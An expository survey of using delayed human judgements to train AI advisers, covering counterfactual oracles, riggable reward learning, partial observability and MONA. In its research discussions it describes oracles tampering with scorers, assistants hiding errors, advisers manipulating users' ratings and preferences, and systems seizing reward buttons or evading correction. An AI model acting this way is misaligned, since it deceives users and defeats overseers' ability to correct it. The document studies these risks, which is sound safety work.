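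That remaining error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want a prediction that turns out false because they acted on it. The paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer.

The original design also restricts what people may do after an erasure. If they put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer, the first oracle's best answer is a forecast of a world influenced by the second one's answer. The question must be precise enough for the automatic system to score. Users can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, so one erasure can provide a lot of training data.

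### Why advice doesn't fit this design

If an erasure hides the job adviser's recommendation, the bookkeeper chooses a job without it. A year later she can say how she likes her job, but she can't judge advice she never received. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly argue that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure.

The developers could turn the advice into a forecast by asking how she would rate a year at the family firm if she took the job. They could score the answer in cases where people took such jobs without seeing the forecast. But those people may have had their own reasons to prefer small firms. Suppose they rate the year 7.5 on average, while the people who would have chosen an insurer would rate a year at a family firm 5.5. If the two groups are equally large and the application forms don't show who belongs to which,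 the oracle will correctly learn to predict 7.5. If an adviser relied on this figure to send everybody to family firms, the average rating would be 6.5.

The developers could also show the bookkeeper the advice and hide only the predicted rating. She would then follow the advice and judge its real consequences without knowing that the system expected a 7. The advice could still influence her rating, but the prediction could not.

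For questions whose answers people need to act on, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle. It must choose from a short list of answers that its users have checked for safety. They act on the answer, observe what happens and only then decide the reward. If the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week, the reward can be

R(o) = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1)

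so that choosing the best of five companies earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

The reward can also depend on the users' opinion. To find out which research project deserves money, the users could fund the oracle's choice and one they pick at random, then later judge how much better the oracle's choice turned out. The random project gives them a comparison, which the bookkeeper doesn't have.

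A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, because naming a company may raise its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. Users must also settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. Otherwise two answers that are harmless separately might combine into a harmful message.

### Objections to counterfactual oracles

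The computer engineer Wei Dai restated the design in the more familiar terms of supervised learning, in which a model learns to match labels, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Here the labels are the outcomes or people's judgements of them. The person who supplies a label may see the question but not the model's answer. Training continues while the system is in use, and an erasure means that the random draw has selected the current case for training. Dai describes Christiano's counterfactual oversight as the same method applied to predicting what a person would say.

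Most of the published objections come from online discussions and rest on argument rather than experiments. One participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* worried that learning would be very slow because most answers receive a reward of zero. Suppose one answer would score −1 and another −4, and one case in 1,000 leads to an erasure. Averaged over all cases, their rewards differ by only 0.003, which random variation can easily hide. Another participant suggested skipping the training step in unscored cases instead of recording a zero, and the objector agreed that this would solve the problem. The rewards then differ by 3 in every case used for training, though such cases remain rare.

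Dai originally wrote that the oracle couldn't tamper with the scoring if the machine that computed the score was secure and only compared the answer with the label. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the machine is still a physical object, and a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Dai first replied that the risk still seemed much smaller than if people read the answer before scoring it. But training can't distinguish a model that tries to answer accurately from one that tries to make the machine report a low error, as long as neither has a chance to tamper. Dai then changed his mind about his original claim, because even a model that aimed at real accuracy could make its answer accurate by changing the label. He concluded that the oracle would have to act as if it had no influence on the label, even if it had some, and he wasn't sure how to train such a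 system.

The design also assumes that the oracle pursues only the reward for the current question. If it also pursued later rewards, it could use an unscored answer to persuade readers to make future questions easier. One participant described a training algorithm that keeps a model unchanged after a success and replaces its settings with random ones after a failure. Over a long run, this algorithm tends to keep models that secure their own future successes. The discussion didn't settle whether more common algorithms could also produce this behaviour. One reply was that most of them optimise the reward within each episode and have no obvious mechanism for favouring rewards in later episodes. Another participant thought the behaviour might still arise, because a system that plans ahead may continue planning past the end of an episode.

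A more ordinary problem with using several oracles is that each learns from prices the others have influenced. If two investment firms each hide one forecast in 1,000 and draw independently, then when one firm's forecast is hidden, the other's is public 99.9% of the time. The firms could avoid this by using the same random draw, but competitors might not agree to that.

Supervised training may not even determine whether a system becomes a counterfactual oracle. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that different policies could fit the same historical data equally well. One might predict what will happen, including the effects of its own answer, while another might predict what would happen without that answer. Data from a time when nobody read the system's answers can't show which policy training has produced.

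### What a small sample misses

If judging a case costs ten times as much as running the policy on it, developers must judge fewer than one case in ten to keep the total cost of judging below that of running the policy. Human assessment usually costs much more than ten times as much. Suppose the job adviser costs 2 cents per case to run and an assessor costs $20 per case. For a million cases, running the adviser costs $20,000, and so does judging one case in 1,000.

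A small sample can be enough to learn common preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. But a predictor has far fewer chances to learn about rare disasters than about the kinds of situations that recur thousands of times in a game.

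Suppose one case in 100,000 ends in disaster, such as someone losing her home because she followed the service's advice. A million cases then include ten disasters on average. If assessors judge one case in 1,000, they judge 1,000 of those cases, which include 0.01 disasters on average. The service would have to advise 100 million people before the assessors could expect to see one disaster, and about 1,000 people would have suffered one by then. If there were ten disasters in the first million cases, the assessors would have to judge about 26% of those cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

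If 1,000 judged cases all turn out well, the developers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three cases in 1,000 end in disaster. A million cases could still include nearly 3,000 disasters.

A capable predictor might recognise some disasters without having seen one, just as Christiano's listener could predict an objection to dropping boxes. This is plausible when the danger is visible in the advice, as in a recommendation to stop paying the mortgage, but less likely when only later events reveal it.

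The developers can improve their chances of finding a disaster by sampling more of the cases that look risky. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of the million cases, perhaps because people mention debts, and these include eight of the ten disasters. If assessors judge 500 flagged cases and 500 others, the expected number of disasters in the sample rises to about 0.4, forty times as many as in a random sample of the same size.

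However, this sample makes disasters look forty times as common as they are. A predictor trained on it without correction may become far too pessimistic, and the adviser may then discourage everyone from changing jobs. The usual correction weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so each flagged case counts as 20 cases and each unflagged case as 1,980. The estimated number of disasters is then correct on average, but an unflagged disaster will almost never appear in the sample, and when one does, it will count as nearly 2,000.

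The filter also makes it partly predictable which cases will be assessed, and the adviser's own choices can affect this. If the filter searches the advice for the word "debt", training may favour risky advice that avoids the word, because assessors will rarely see such advice. A filter that uses only what the person said before the advice is harder for the adviser to avoid. The developers should keep sampling unflagged cases, since they have no other way to discover which dangers the filter misses.

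### An early attempt to predict slow judgements

Counterfactual oversight depends on a model that can predict what people conclude after careful thought. The research organisation Ought and researchers at Oxford tried to build a test of this ability in the late 2010s. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that one such judgement can take five hours of research, so the team wanted to combine a few slow judgements with many quick ones from the same people.

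Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 26,500 judgements from more than 800 people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. In one task, people estimated which of two quantities was larger, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and could search the web for evidence. In both tasks, they gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice. They made the last revision within about four minutes for the estimates and eight minutes for the political statements.

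The researchers then tested how well various algorithms predicted a person's final probability. They also removed all but about 3% of the final judgements from the training data, to imitate a project that could afford very few. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better:

| Prediction method | Politics, all final judgements | Politics, about 3% | Estimates, all final judgements | Estimates, about 3% |
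|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural network that learns features of people and questions | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Regression on other people's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |

The regression was the best method in most of the tests, but its advantage was modest. An error of 0.098 corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. The regression also didn't use the content of the question, so it couldn't predict anything about a question that nobody had answered, and counterfactual oversight needs such predictions for nearly every case.

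Removing most of the slow judgements did little harm in the political task, but Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset is a poor test of quick judgements because people's quick and slow answers were too similar. The researchers also couldn't reliably distinguish real differences between people from noise, and there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn from the wording. They recommend tasks that need more research and allow richer answers than a probability. They had tried asking researchers how useful they found machine learning papers, but didn't get enough data.

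Today's language models have much more of the general knowledge that these algorithms lacked. More factual knowledge would probably have helped on the political task, where a simple method that was given the correct answers, and predicted the average probability people gave to true or false statements, had an error of 0.112. Such knowledge would help less with the bookkeeper's rating, which depends on her taste and on a year that hasn't happened yet. *TellOnce*'s results for simulated users suggest that recent models still find taste difficult to predict.

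### Whether slow verification limits the data

In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue that slow feedback will limit any method that learns mainly from large amounts of data. FIL stands for "feedback information loop", the time between a system's prediction and the result of checking it. They observe that DeepSeek-R1 and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero each trained on about five million examples, each of which a computer could check in less than a second. A million checks done one after another would take 114 years if each took an hour, and more than 19,000 years if each took a week.

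Checks can also run in parallel, and the paper's formula allows for this:

M = k × B / τ

Here M is the number of checks that developers can complete, k is the number that run at the same time, B is the total time available and τ is the duration of one check. For the job adviser τ is a year, but thousands of people's cases can be followed during the same year. With k = 365,000, the number of cases outstanding at the large advice service described earlier, the formula gives 3.65 million judgements in ten years. That is not far below the five million examples in the comparison with DeepSeek-R1, but at $20 each the judgements would cost $73 million.

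Running checks in parallel doesn't save time when each round of training depends on the results of the previous one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained in 10,400 steps. If each step had to wait a year for judgements of the latest version's answers, the training would take 10,400 years. The delay therefore limits how often developers can correct a new version's behaviour. They can also collect only as many judgements as their budget and people's willingness to reply allow.

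Training could continue in the meantime if a model predicted the judgements. Rozanov and colleagues doubt that this removes the limit, because the model needs its own training data and differs from reality in ways that matter more when real checks are slow. Counterfactual oversight steadily supplies real judgements that can be used to find those differences, but these judgements arrive as late as any others.

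Their own proposal is to use human expertise to avoid wasting checks on poor candidates. If each candidate solution has a probability p of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one in M checks is

1 − (1 − p)^M

With ten checks and p = 1%, the chance is about 10%. If expert knowledge raises p to 20%, the chance is about 89%. Rozanov and colleagues tested the approach on programs for graphics processors, which take between 2 and 30 minutes to check. They divided the task into stages that an expert would recognise, such as making the program run before making it fast. They report better results than existing methods. Human careers advisers could supply similar early checks for the job adviser, such as whether it has confirmed the salary and the terms of the contract. The developers could then save the yearly judgements for advice with no obvious fault.

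## How a system can influence the judgement it is trained on

The bookkeeper's rating of 7 forms over the twelve months after the first March, and it depends on what happens to her, what she finds out and what she comes to want from a job. The adviser can raise the rating by recommending a job that suits her, which is what the developers hope for. But the adviser can also tell her in March that most people have doubts in the autumn and are later glad they stayed. If people who read that sentence give ratings half a point higher a year later, training will make the sentence more common, whether or not their jobs are any better.

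This can happen without the adviser planning it. But a more capable system that stays in touch with the bookkeeper all year has many more ways to affect her rating, and it may be able to plan ahead and use them.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses an example to show why timing matters. An agent that has to maximise the reward somebody wrote on a paper in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what that reward is. If it has to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write that reward itself. Similarly, when the adviser speaks to the bookkeeper, she has not yet made her later assessment, so the adviser can still influence it.

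### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn what their reward should be while they are already acting on it. A history h is the full list of the agent's actions and the observations that followed them. A reward function R gives each complete history a number. The learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability once the history is complete:

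P(R | h)

For the job adviser, h includes the advice, any messages during the year and the bookkeeper's answers. Each R is one view of what makes a job good for her. Since h includes the adviser's own actions, those actions can affect which R appears most likely.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives a reward of 1. Whether asking one parent is a sound way to learn depends on what the parents would say.

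Suppose the parents always agree, and are equally likely to favour either career. Then it makes no difference which of them the child asks, because the answer only reveals a fact about the family. Such a process is uninfluenceable. If μ stands for a possible world, here a pair of parental opinions, there must be some rule P(R | μ) that fixes the reward in each world. The history then serves only as evidence about which world is the real one:

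P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Now suppose the mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor. The child can choose a career by choosing a parent, so the process is riggable, which means that its expected conclusion depends on the agent's policy. For a policy π, the expected conclusion is an average of reward functions:

sum over all h of P(h | π) × [sum over all R of P(R | h) × R]

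A process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change which world is the real one. But an unriggable process can still be influenced. If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the child hears "banker" half the time from either of them, so the expected conclusion is the same whichever parent the child asks. Yet whenever the parents disagree, which parent the child asks decides the career, and no fact about the family could make both answers correct.

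An agent can exploit this. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for the two colours. White's victory is still rewarded half the time, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

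Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible worlds leads to the same best behaviour. This equivalence doesn't make the child's method sensible, because the matching uninfluenceable process for the coin-toss family has peculiar rewards. If both parents favour banking, the "correct" reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

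### Worse by every standard

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose again that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right:

| Choice | Value as a banker | Value as a doctor | Reward function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker, worth 9 |
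| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor, worth 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. But an agent that maximises the reward it ends up with asks the mother, because that gives it 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. They also show that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to do so.

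They also ran the example as a small computer game. An agent on a grid of twelve squares could walk to the father, the mother, some money worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent, whose reward was determined by the first parent it asked, with one whose reward was always determined by the mother's answer.

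| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Value by its own measure | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
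| Always the same, either career equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent had in effect learned that any parent would say "doctor". As long as it asked nobody, its reward was an equal mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so the money was worth 5 to it. Asking would have reduced that value to zero.

A job adviser could do the same if it decided who receives the follow-up message. If the developers record a 6 for everyone it doesn't contact, the adviser gains by writing only to people who seem likely to give more than 6. It could also gain by choosing the question, since someone with a short commute and a low salary will answer "How is your daily life?" differently from "How is your career going?" The developers can prevent both by fixing the recipients, date and wording before the adviser gives any advice.

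The second agent in the experiment uses the idea behind counterfactual oracles. Its reward is whatever the person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, so it can't gain by changing what the person actually says. This is hard to apply to the bookkeeper, because without the advice she might never have worked at the family firm. Erasures don't suit advice for the same reason.

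Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, developers have to settle a great deal in advance, but they usually wait for an outcome because they couldn't do that.

### What the assessor never sees

Even if the assessor's standard stays fixed, training can go wrong when she sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs graphics software and can hide the error messages. An assessor who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failed installation.

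Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one −1 and an untouched computer 0. This installation has a 30% chance of success. When the screen is empty, the assessor believes there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so she values an empty screen at −0.2.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.2 |
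| Tries, and shows any error | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −0.4 | 0.16 |

The best choice is to leave the computer alone, but training on her judgements favours trying and hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues prove that this is part of a general pattern. They compare how good a result looks to the assessor with how good it is, and average the overestimates and underestimates separately:

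value to the assessor = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Training raises the left-hand side. If it ends with a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy looks at least as good as the best one despite having a lower true value, so it must lead to larger overestimates than the best policy does, smaller underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy gains by making its results look better than they are, and overjustification when a policy gives up true value to make a good impression.

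Overjustification can occur even when a system gives only true information. Suppose an installation succeeds without displaying a message. The result is worth 1, but the assessor values what she sees at only 0.4. If the assistant prints a long log that proves the success, the time she spends reading it reduces the value by 0.1, and she rates the result at 0.9. Training therefore favours the log, although the silent success was worth more. A job adviser might send monthly reports on everything it had considered, because people who see the effort give higher ratings.

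Waiting helps when the hidden fact comes to light before the person gives a rating. A failed installation will probably become obvious within days. But suppose the family firm pays less into the bookkeeper's pension than it promised, and she doesn't find out until she retires. Her rating after one year or ten will be the same as if the firm had paid in full. The customer in the simulated shop who overpaid for her dishwasher was in the same position, because she never heard of the cheaper one.

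A delay also affects which kinds of harmful recommendation a system still makes after training. Suppose two bad recommendations each raise the rating by 1 through some visible benefit and lower it by 4 if the person discovers the harm. The person has a 5% chance of discovering the first harm each month and a 0.5% chance of discovering the second. After a year, people will have discovered the first in 46% of cases and the second in about 6%. The average effect on the rating is then −0.84 for the first and +0.77 for the second, so training discourages the first recommendation and encourages the second. The developers would have to wait about five years before the second harm cancelled out its visible benefit, and no delay would be long enough for a harm that nobody can ever discover.

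The assessor's evidence may also come from the system itself. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely tells her it is growing. They exclude this case from their analysis by assuming that what the assessor sees depends only on the state of the world. That assumption would fail for a job adviser that sent the bookkeeper updates on her pension, because by the second March she might know little about the pension except what the adviser had told her.

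### Correcting for what the assessor believes

If the developers knew what the assessor believed, they could try to work back from her judgements to what she values. In the software example, she gives an empty screen −0.2. If they know that she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and that a failure is worth −1 to her, they can solve

0.8 × (value of an untouched computer) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2

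and conclude that an untouched computer is worth 0, which is correct. The trained assistant would then leave the computer alone.

The result depends on the developers being right about her beliefs. If they thought she had put the chance of a hidden failure at 50%, they would conclude that an untouched computer was worth 0.6. The assistant would then refuse an installation with a 70% chance of success, because its expected value is only 0.4.

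Even a perfect model of her beliefs may not be enough to determine her values. Suppose she has never judged a failure that she could see, so the developers don't know how she values one. Her −0.2 fits values of 0 for an untouched computer and −1 for a failure, but it fits 0.25 and −2 equally well. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that it disappears in some situations but in others can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results. In small experiments, they found that accounting for the assessor's limited view could improve performance.

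Lang has continued this work with Patrick Forré in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). For a year-long assessment, a model of the bookkeeper's beliefs would need to cover what she has noticed, what she has heard from colleagues and the adviser, and what she takes silence to mean. If she hears nothing about the training course for three months, she may assume that it is going ahead or that the owner has forgotten it. The developers would need to know which she assumes, and the adviser could change that with one message.

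### When the advice changes the person

A year at the family firm may also change what the bookkeeper wants. RLHS bases the reward on hindsight value, so a simulator's predictions replace her beliefs about the facts. But this doesn't correct for changes in her wishes, because she still judges the outcome by those she has after talking to the assistant.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. In standard reinforcement learning, one reward function scores every step from one situation to the next. In the paper's model, a person has a state θ that can change, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The same step can therefore score well under one θ and badly under another, and the system's actions can change the person's θ.

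Suppose that by the standards she has in the first March, the bookkeeper would rate a year at the insurer 7 and a year at the family firm 5. If she joins the insurer, her standards stay the same. If she joins the family firm, the adviser tells her each week that ambition makes people miserable, and after two months she has come to agree. By her new standards, the family firm deserves an 8. The better job for her then depends on whose standards the developers use:

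| Standards used | Family firm | Insurer | What the choice permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers in the first March | 5 | 7 | Ignoring anything she learns about herself during the year |
| Hers in the second March | 8 | 7 | Changing her wishes to suit the job |
| Hers in each month, averaged | 7.5 | 7 | Changing her wishes as early as possible |

A later assessment normally uses the standards she has in the second March, because that is when the developers ask her. The developers could instead write down what she wants in the first March and judge the adviser by that. But she may have been wrong then about what she would enjoy, and correcting such mistakes is one of the main reasons to wait.

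They could also try to use the standards she would have had after a year without the adviser. Nobody can observe those, and she might have spent that year at the insurer. A more cautious rule would allow a recommendation only if it was better by both her old and her new standards. The insurer is better by her old standards and the family firm is better by her new ones, so the adviser could recommend neither. Most important decisions change people to some extent, so this rule would often prevent the adviser from making a recommendation.

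*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment for cases where people's preferences can change. Each definition may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. The paper also shows that existing training techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence in these cases.

A change of mind isn't always a fault. The bookkeeper may have learned over the year, with no help from the adviser, that she is happier in an office of six people. She would then have discovered a fact about herself, as in an uninfluenceable process. If weekly messages talked her into the same opinion, the adviser helped to create it. She would sincerely give an 8 in both cases, so the developers can't tell from the rating which happened. They could compare her with people who joined similar firms without receiving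 the messages, if enough such people agreed to take part.

### Real-world signals steered by the user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that training should rely much less on human judgement. They criticise what they call prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for an agent that works on global warming.

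A person's report also counts as grounded if it describes an effect on her, for example whether a cake tasted good or how tired she was after exercising. By this definition, the bookkeeper's later assessment is a grounded reward and her immediate rating isn't.

To keep such an agent under the user's control, Silver and Sutton suggest computing its reward with a neural network that receives the agent's interactions with both the user and the world. If the user asks for help with her fitness, the network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps into a reward that the agent pursues from day to day. She also reports how satisfied she is, and her reports are used to adjust how the network combines the signals, with the aim of increasing her satisfaction. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to support a large amount of learning. This approach would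 suit tasks with long delays, since the daily signals could serve as provisional rewards between her reports.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that every combination of such signals would be dangerous as the goal of a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that was extremely good at raising a fitness score might do so by forcing the user to exercise. The user's feedback only selects one of these combinations, which Byrnes argues is no help if all of them lead to disaster. When developers notice bad behaviour today, they change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to stop working, because an agent that plans well enough could foresee the correction and hide what it was doing.

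Byrnes admits that he had to guess at the details of the proposal. He imagines the network as a set of weights on about a hundred measurements, but a neural network could also learn that exercise is good only up to a point. That would deal with the simplest version of his example, but not with the agent's influence on the feedback, because the network's input includes conversations that the agent helps to shape. A language tutor whose reward is an exam result could persuade its user that she only wants to order coffee in Spanish, and she would then pass an easy exam and report that she was satisfied. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a reward that users can adjust during learning is almost certainly riggable.

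The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports two reasons why Silver and Sutton think learning from experience might improve safety. Agents in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust, and slow processes such as medical studies would hold back reckless progress. Learning from consequences helps only if they show up in the signals the agents learn from. Slow studies do give people more time, but they also delay the discovery that an agent is doing harm.

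Byrnes considers a shorter horizon as a remedy, such as rewarding fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have much less reason to seize control of anything, but it would also lose the ability to make long-term plans, which is one of the proposal's main attractions. Byrnes believes a safe reward function probably exists, but says neither he nor anyone else has found it.

### A button pressed after a year

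In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes examines a scheme in which people deliberately delay their judgement. The developers connect a system's reward to a physical button and let the system see them press it a few times. They then give the system $100,000 and promise it a button press if it earns them $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, they wait a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other "funny business". The police or the public may also notice problems in that time.

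The developers don't need to understand how the system made the money. Byrnes expects the scheme to produce a lot of useful work for a while, but he calls it a terrible plan because a system capable enough to seize the button, or to manipulate the people who press it, would do so.

Byrnes's argument assumes that the system learns to value the button press and treats its work only as a way to get it. The press comes immediately before every reward and is easy to recognise, so a learning algorithm will readily credit it with the reward. Byrnes compares the press to an addictive drug. The developers would also have to make the system's other motives weaker than its desire for the press, and keep their promises so that the system continued working for the reward.

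One reader contrasted this with an argument by Alex Turner. Suppose a person presses a reward button just after a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward, so the robot may come to value tidying. It might then avoid pressing the button on its own, because doing so could change its values.

Byrnes replied that the two arguments are compatible. Turner denies that every trained system must want the press, whereas Byrnes claims that developers can produce one that does. Turner was also probably thinking of methods such as PPO, which directly make rewarded actions more likely, while Byrnes is thinking of systems that learn to predict how good a situation will be and then plan how to reach good ones.

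When a judgement comes a year after the work, its effect on the system depends largely on how it is delivered. If the system sees somebody press a button to give the judgement, the press is the obvious thing for it to value. But the developers can instead record the work and apply the judgement to the record later, as they do when they correct a provisional reward. Training then strengthens the recorded actions without the system ever seeing a press.

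Byrnes discusses a similar arrangement in which the developers sometimes pause the system when it sends an email, read and score the email, and then restart the system with the reward already applied. He doubts that this would be enough, because people can reward only what they notice. He expects the system to learn to value seeming to do the task, and to avoid getting caught misbehaving. A reader compared this to punishing students for cheating on a test, after which some conclude that cheating is wrong and others wait to cheat until the teacher leaves the room.

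Another reader thought that a system which wanted only reward might be safer than one with hidden long-term aims, provided it cared only about the current episode. That protection weakens as the delay before the reward grows. If the reward for a task arrives after a year, the episode must last a year for the system to care about it, which gives the system plenty of time to try to take control of the button.

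Byrnes also quotes a design by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the rewards are secret codes. The first code gives the system 99% of all the value it can ever obtain, and the second gives it 99% of the remainder, so after two codes only 0.01% is left. Such a system has little reason to risk the next code for the sake of later ones. But the design requires codes to be supplied fairly rapidly. Bostrom warns that the system may doubt that its operators will hand over the codes, since they could change their minds or become incapacitated. A year's wait makes both more likely, and may make seizing the codes seem safer than waiting.

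This debate rests almost entirely on argument, because nobody has trained a system under such a scheme.

### How long to wait

A longer delay shows the assessor more of the consequences, and it gives the system more time to influence her. A rough calculation shows how the two effects compete. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, an assessor who has seen t months of consequences could be missing up to 10 × 0.9^(t+1) points of value. Suppose the adviser stays in touch with the bookkeeper and can shift her rating by c points each month. The largest possible error is then

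10 × 0.9^(t+1) + c × t

The error is smallest after about 21 months if c is 0.1, at 3.1 points, and after about 11 months if c is 0.3, at 6.1 points. If c is above 0.9, the error only grows with time, and the developers would do better not to wait. Nobody has measured c for a real system, and it probably isn't constant, since a persuasive adviser may have most of its effect in the first few weeks.

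The developers can make c smaller without shortening the delay. They can prevent the adviser from contacting the bookkeeper after the first conversation and have somebody else send the follow-up message. They can also give the assessor evidence that the adviser didn't supply, such as a statement from the pension provider. But if the adviser can't contact the bookkeeper, it can't help her in June, when she learns that the training course is off and might want advice.

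Cutting off contact also does not undo the influence of the first conversation. A remark in March about doubts in the autumn can still affect her rating a year later. Advance approval avoids that year of possible influence because the assessor judges before the consequences begin, but she still reads what the adviser has written before judging.

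## Approving actions in advance instead of waiting for results

The developers could have used advance approval, with a careers expert scoring the adviser's recommendation in the first March, before the bookkeeper accepted either job. The expert would have read her conversation with the adviser and based his score on how well the family firm would probably suit her. The developers would have trained on his score the same week, and nothing that happened at the firm afterwards would have changed it.

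Advance approval resembles the immediate ratings that taught the shopping assistant in RLHS to exaggerate, since in both cases somebody judges a forecast. But the adviser isn't trying to sell the expert a job, and the expert can spend days on a case and check the facts himself. Under advance approval, the training algorithm also gives an action no credit for later rewards.

### How distant rewards train planning

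The main experiments on this idea come from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines "myopic optimization", in which training optimizes only the current action, with "non-myopic approval", in which the assessor looks ahead.

In the blog post *MONA*, which has the same short title as the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two ways a trained system can come to take account of the future. An assessor can think ahead and give higher rewards to actions he expects to be useful later, in which case he can reward only the foresight he has himself. Or the training algorithm can credit earlier actions with later rewards, which is where reinforcement learning normally gets most of its power. This reinforces any early action that tends to come before a high reward, even if nobody understands the connection.

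The job adviser's remark about doubts in the autumn could become more common this way, and so could longer plans for securing the reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that rewards for distant results encourage "convergent instrumental subgoals", aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off.

Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, had earlier argued that a small mistake in a reward for results can make a catastrophic plan the best way to earn that reward. He argued that this is unlikely to happen with a small mistake in approving single actions, because the assessor would have to approve the catastrophic actions.

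The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed. Suppose an agent collects berries, and an assessor approves whatever he expects to lead to more of them. Ngo argued that if the assessor predicts correctly, he will also approve of the agent gaining power, since power helps to collect berries. Shah replied that a person would disapprove if he saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Shah is probably right about anything so blatant, but the protection then depends on the assessor caring about more than the predicted harvest.

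The podcast host Daniel Filan raised a subtler example of Ngo's in an interview with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the assessor imagines the finished book and likes it, without realising that it would be propaganda. His approval rewards the first step towards propaganda. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that the first steps of a scheme usually look odd for the task, and that training discourages them as long as they score lower than honest work. A good opening paragraph doesn't look odd, so his argument doesn't cover this case.

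### What each method maximises

When an agent chooses an action at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the expected value of

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … to the end of the episode

where r is the reward at each step and γ again reduces the weight of later steps. MONA trains it to maximise only

r(i) + a(i)

where a(i) is the approval, the assessor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

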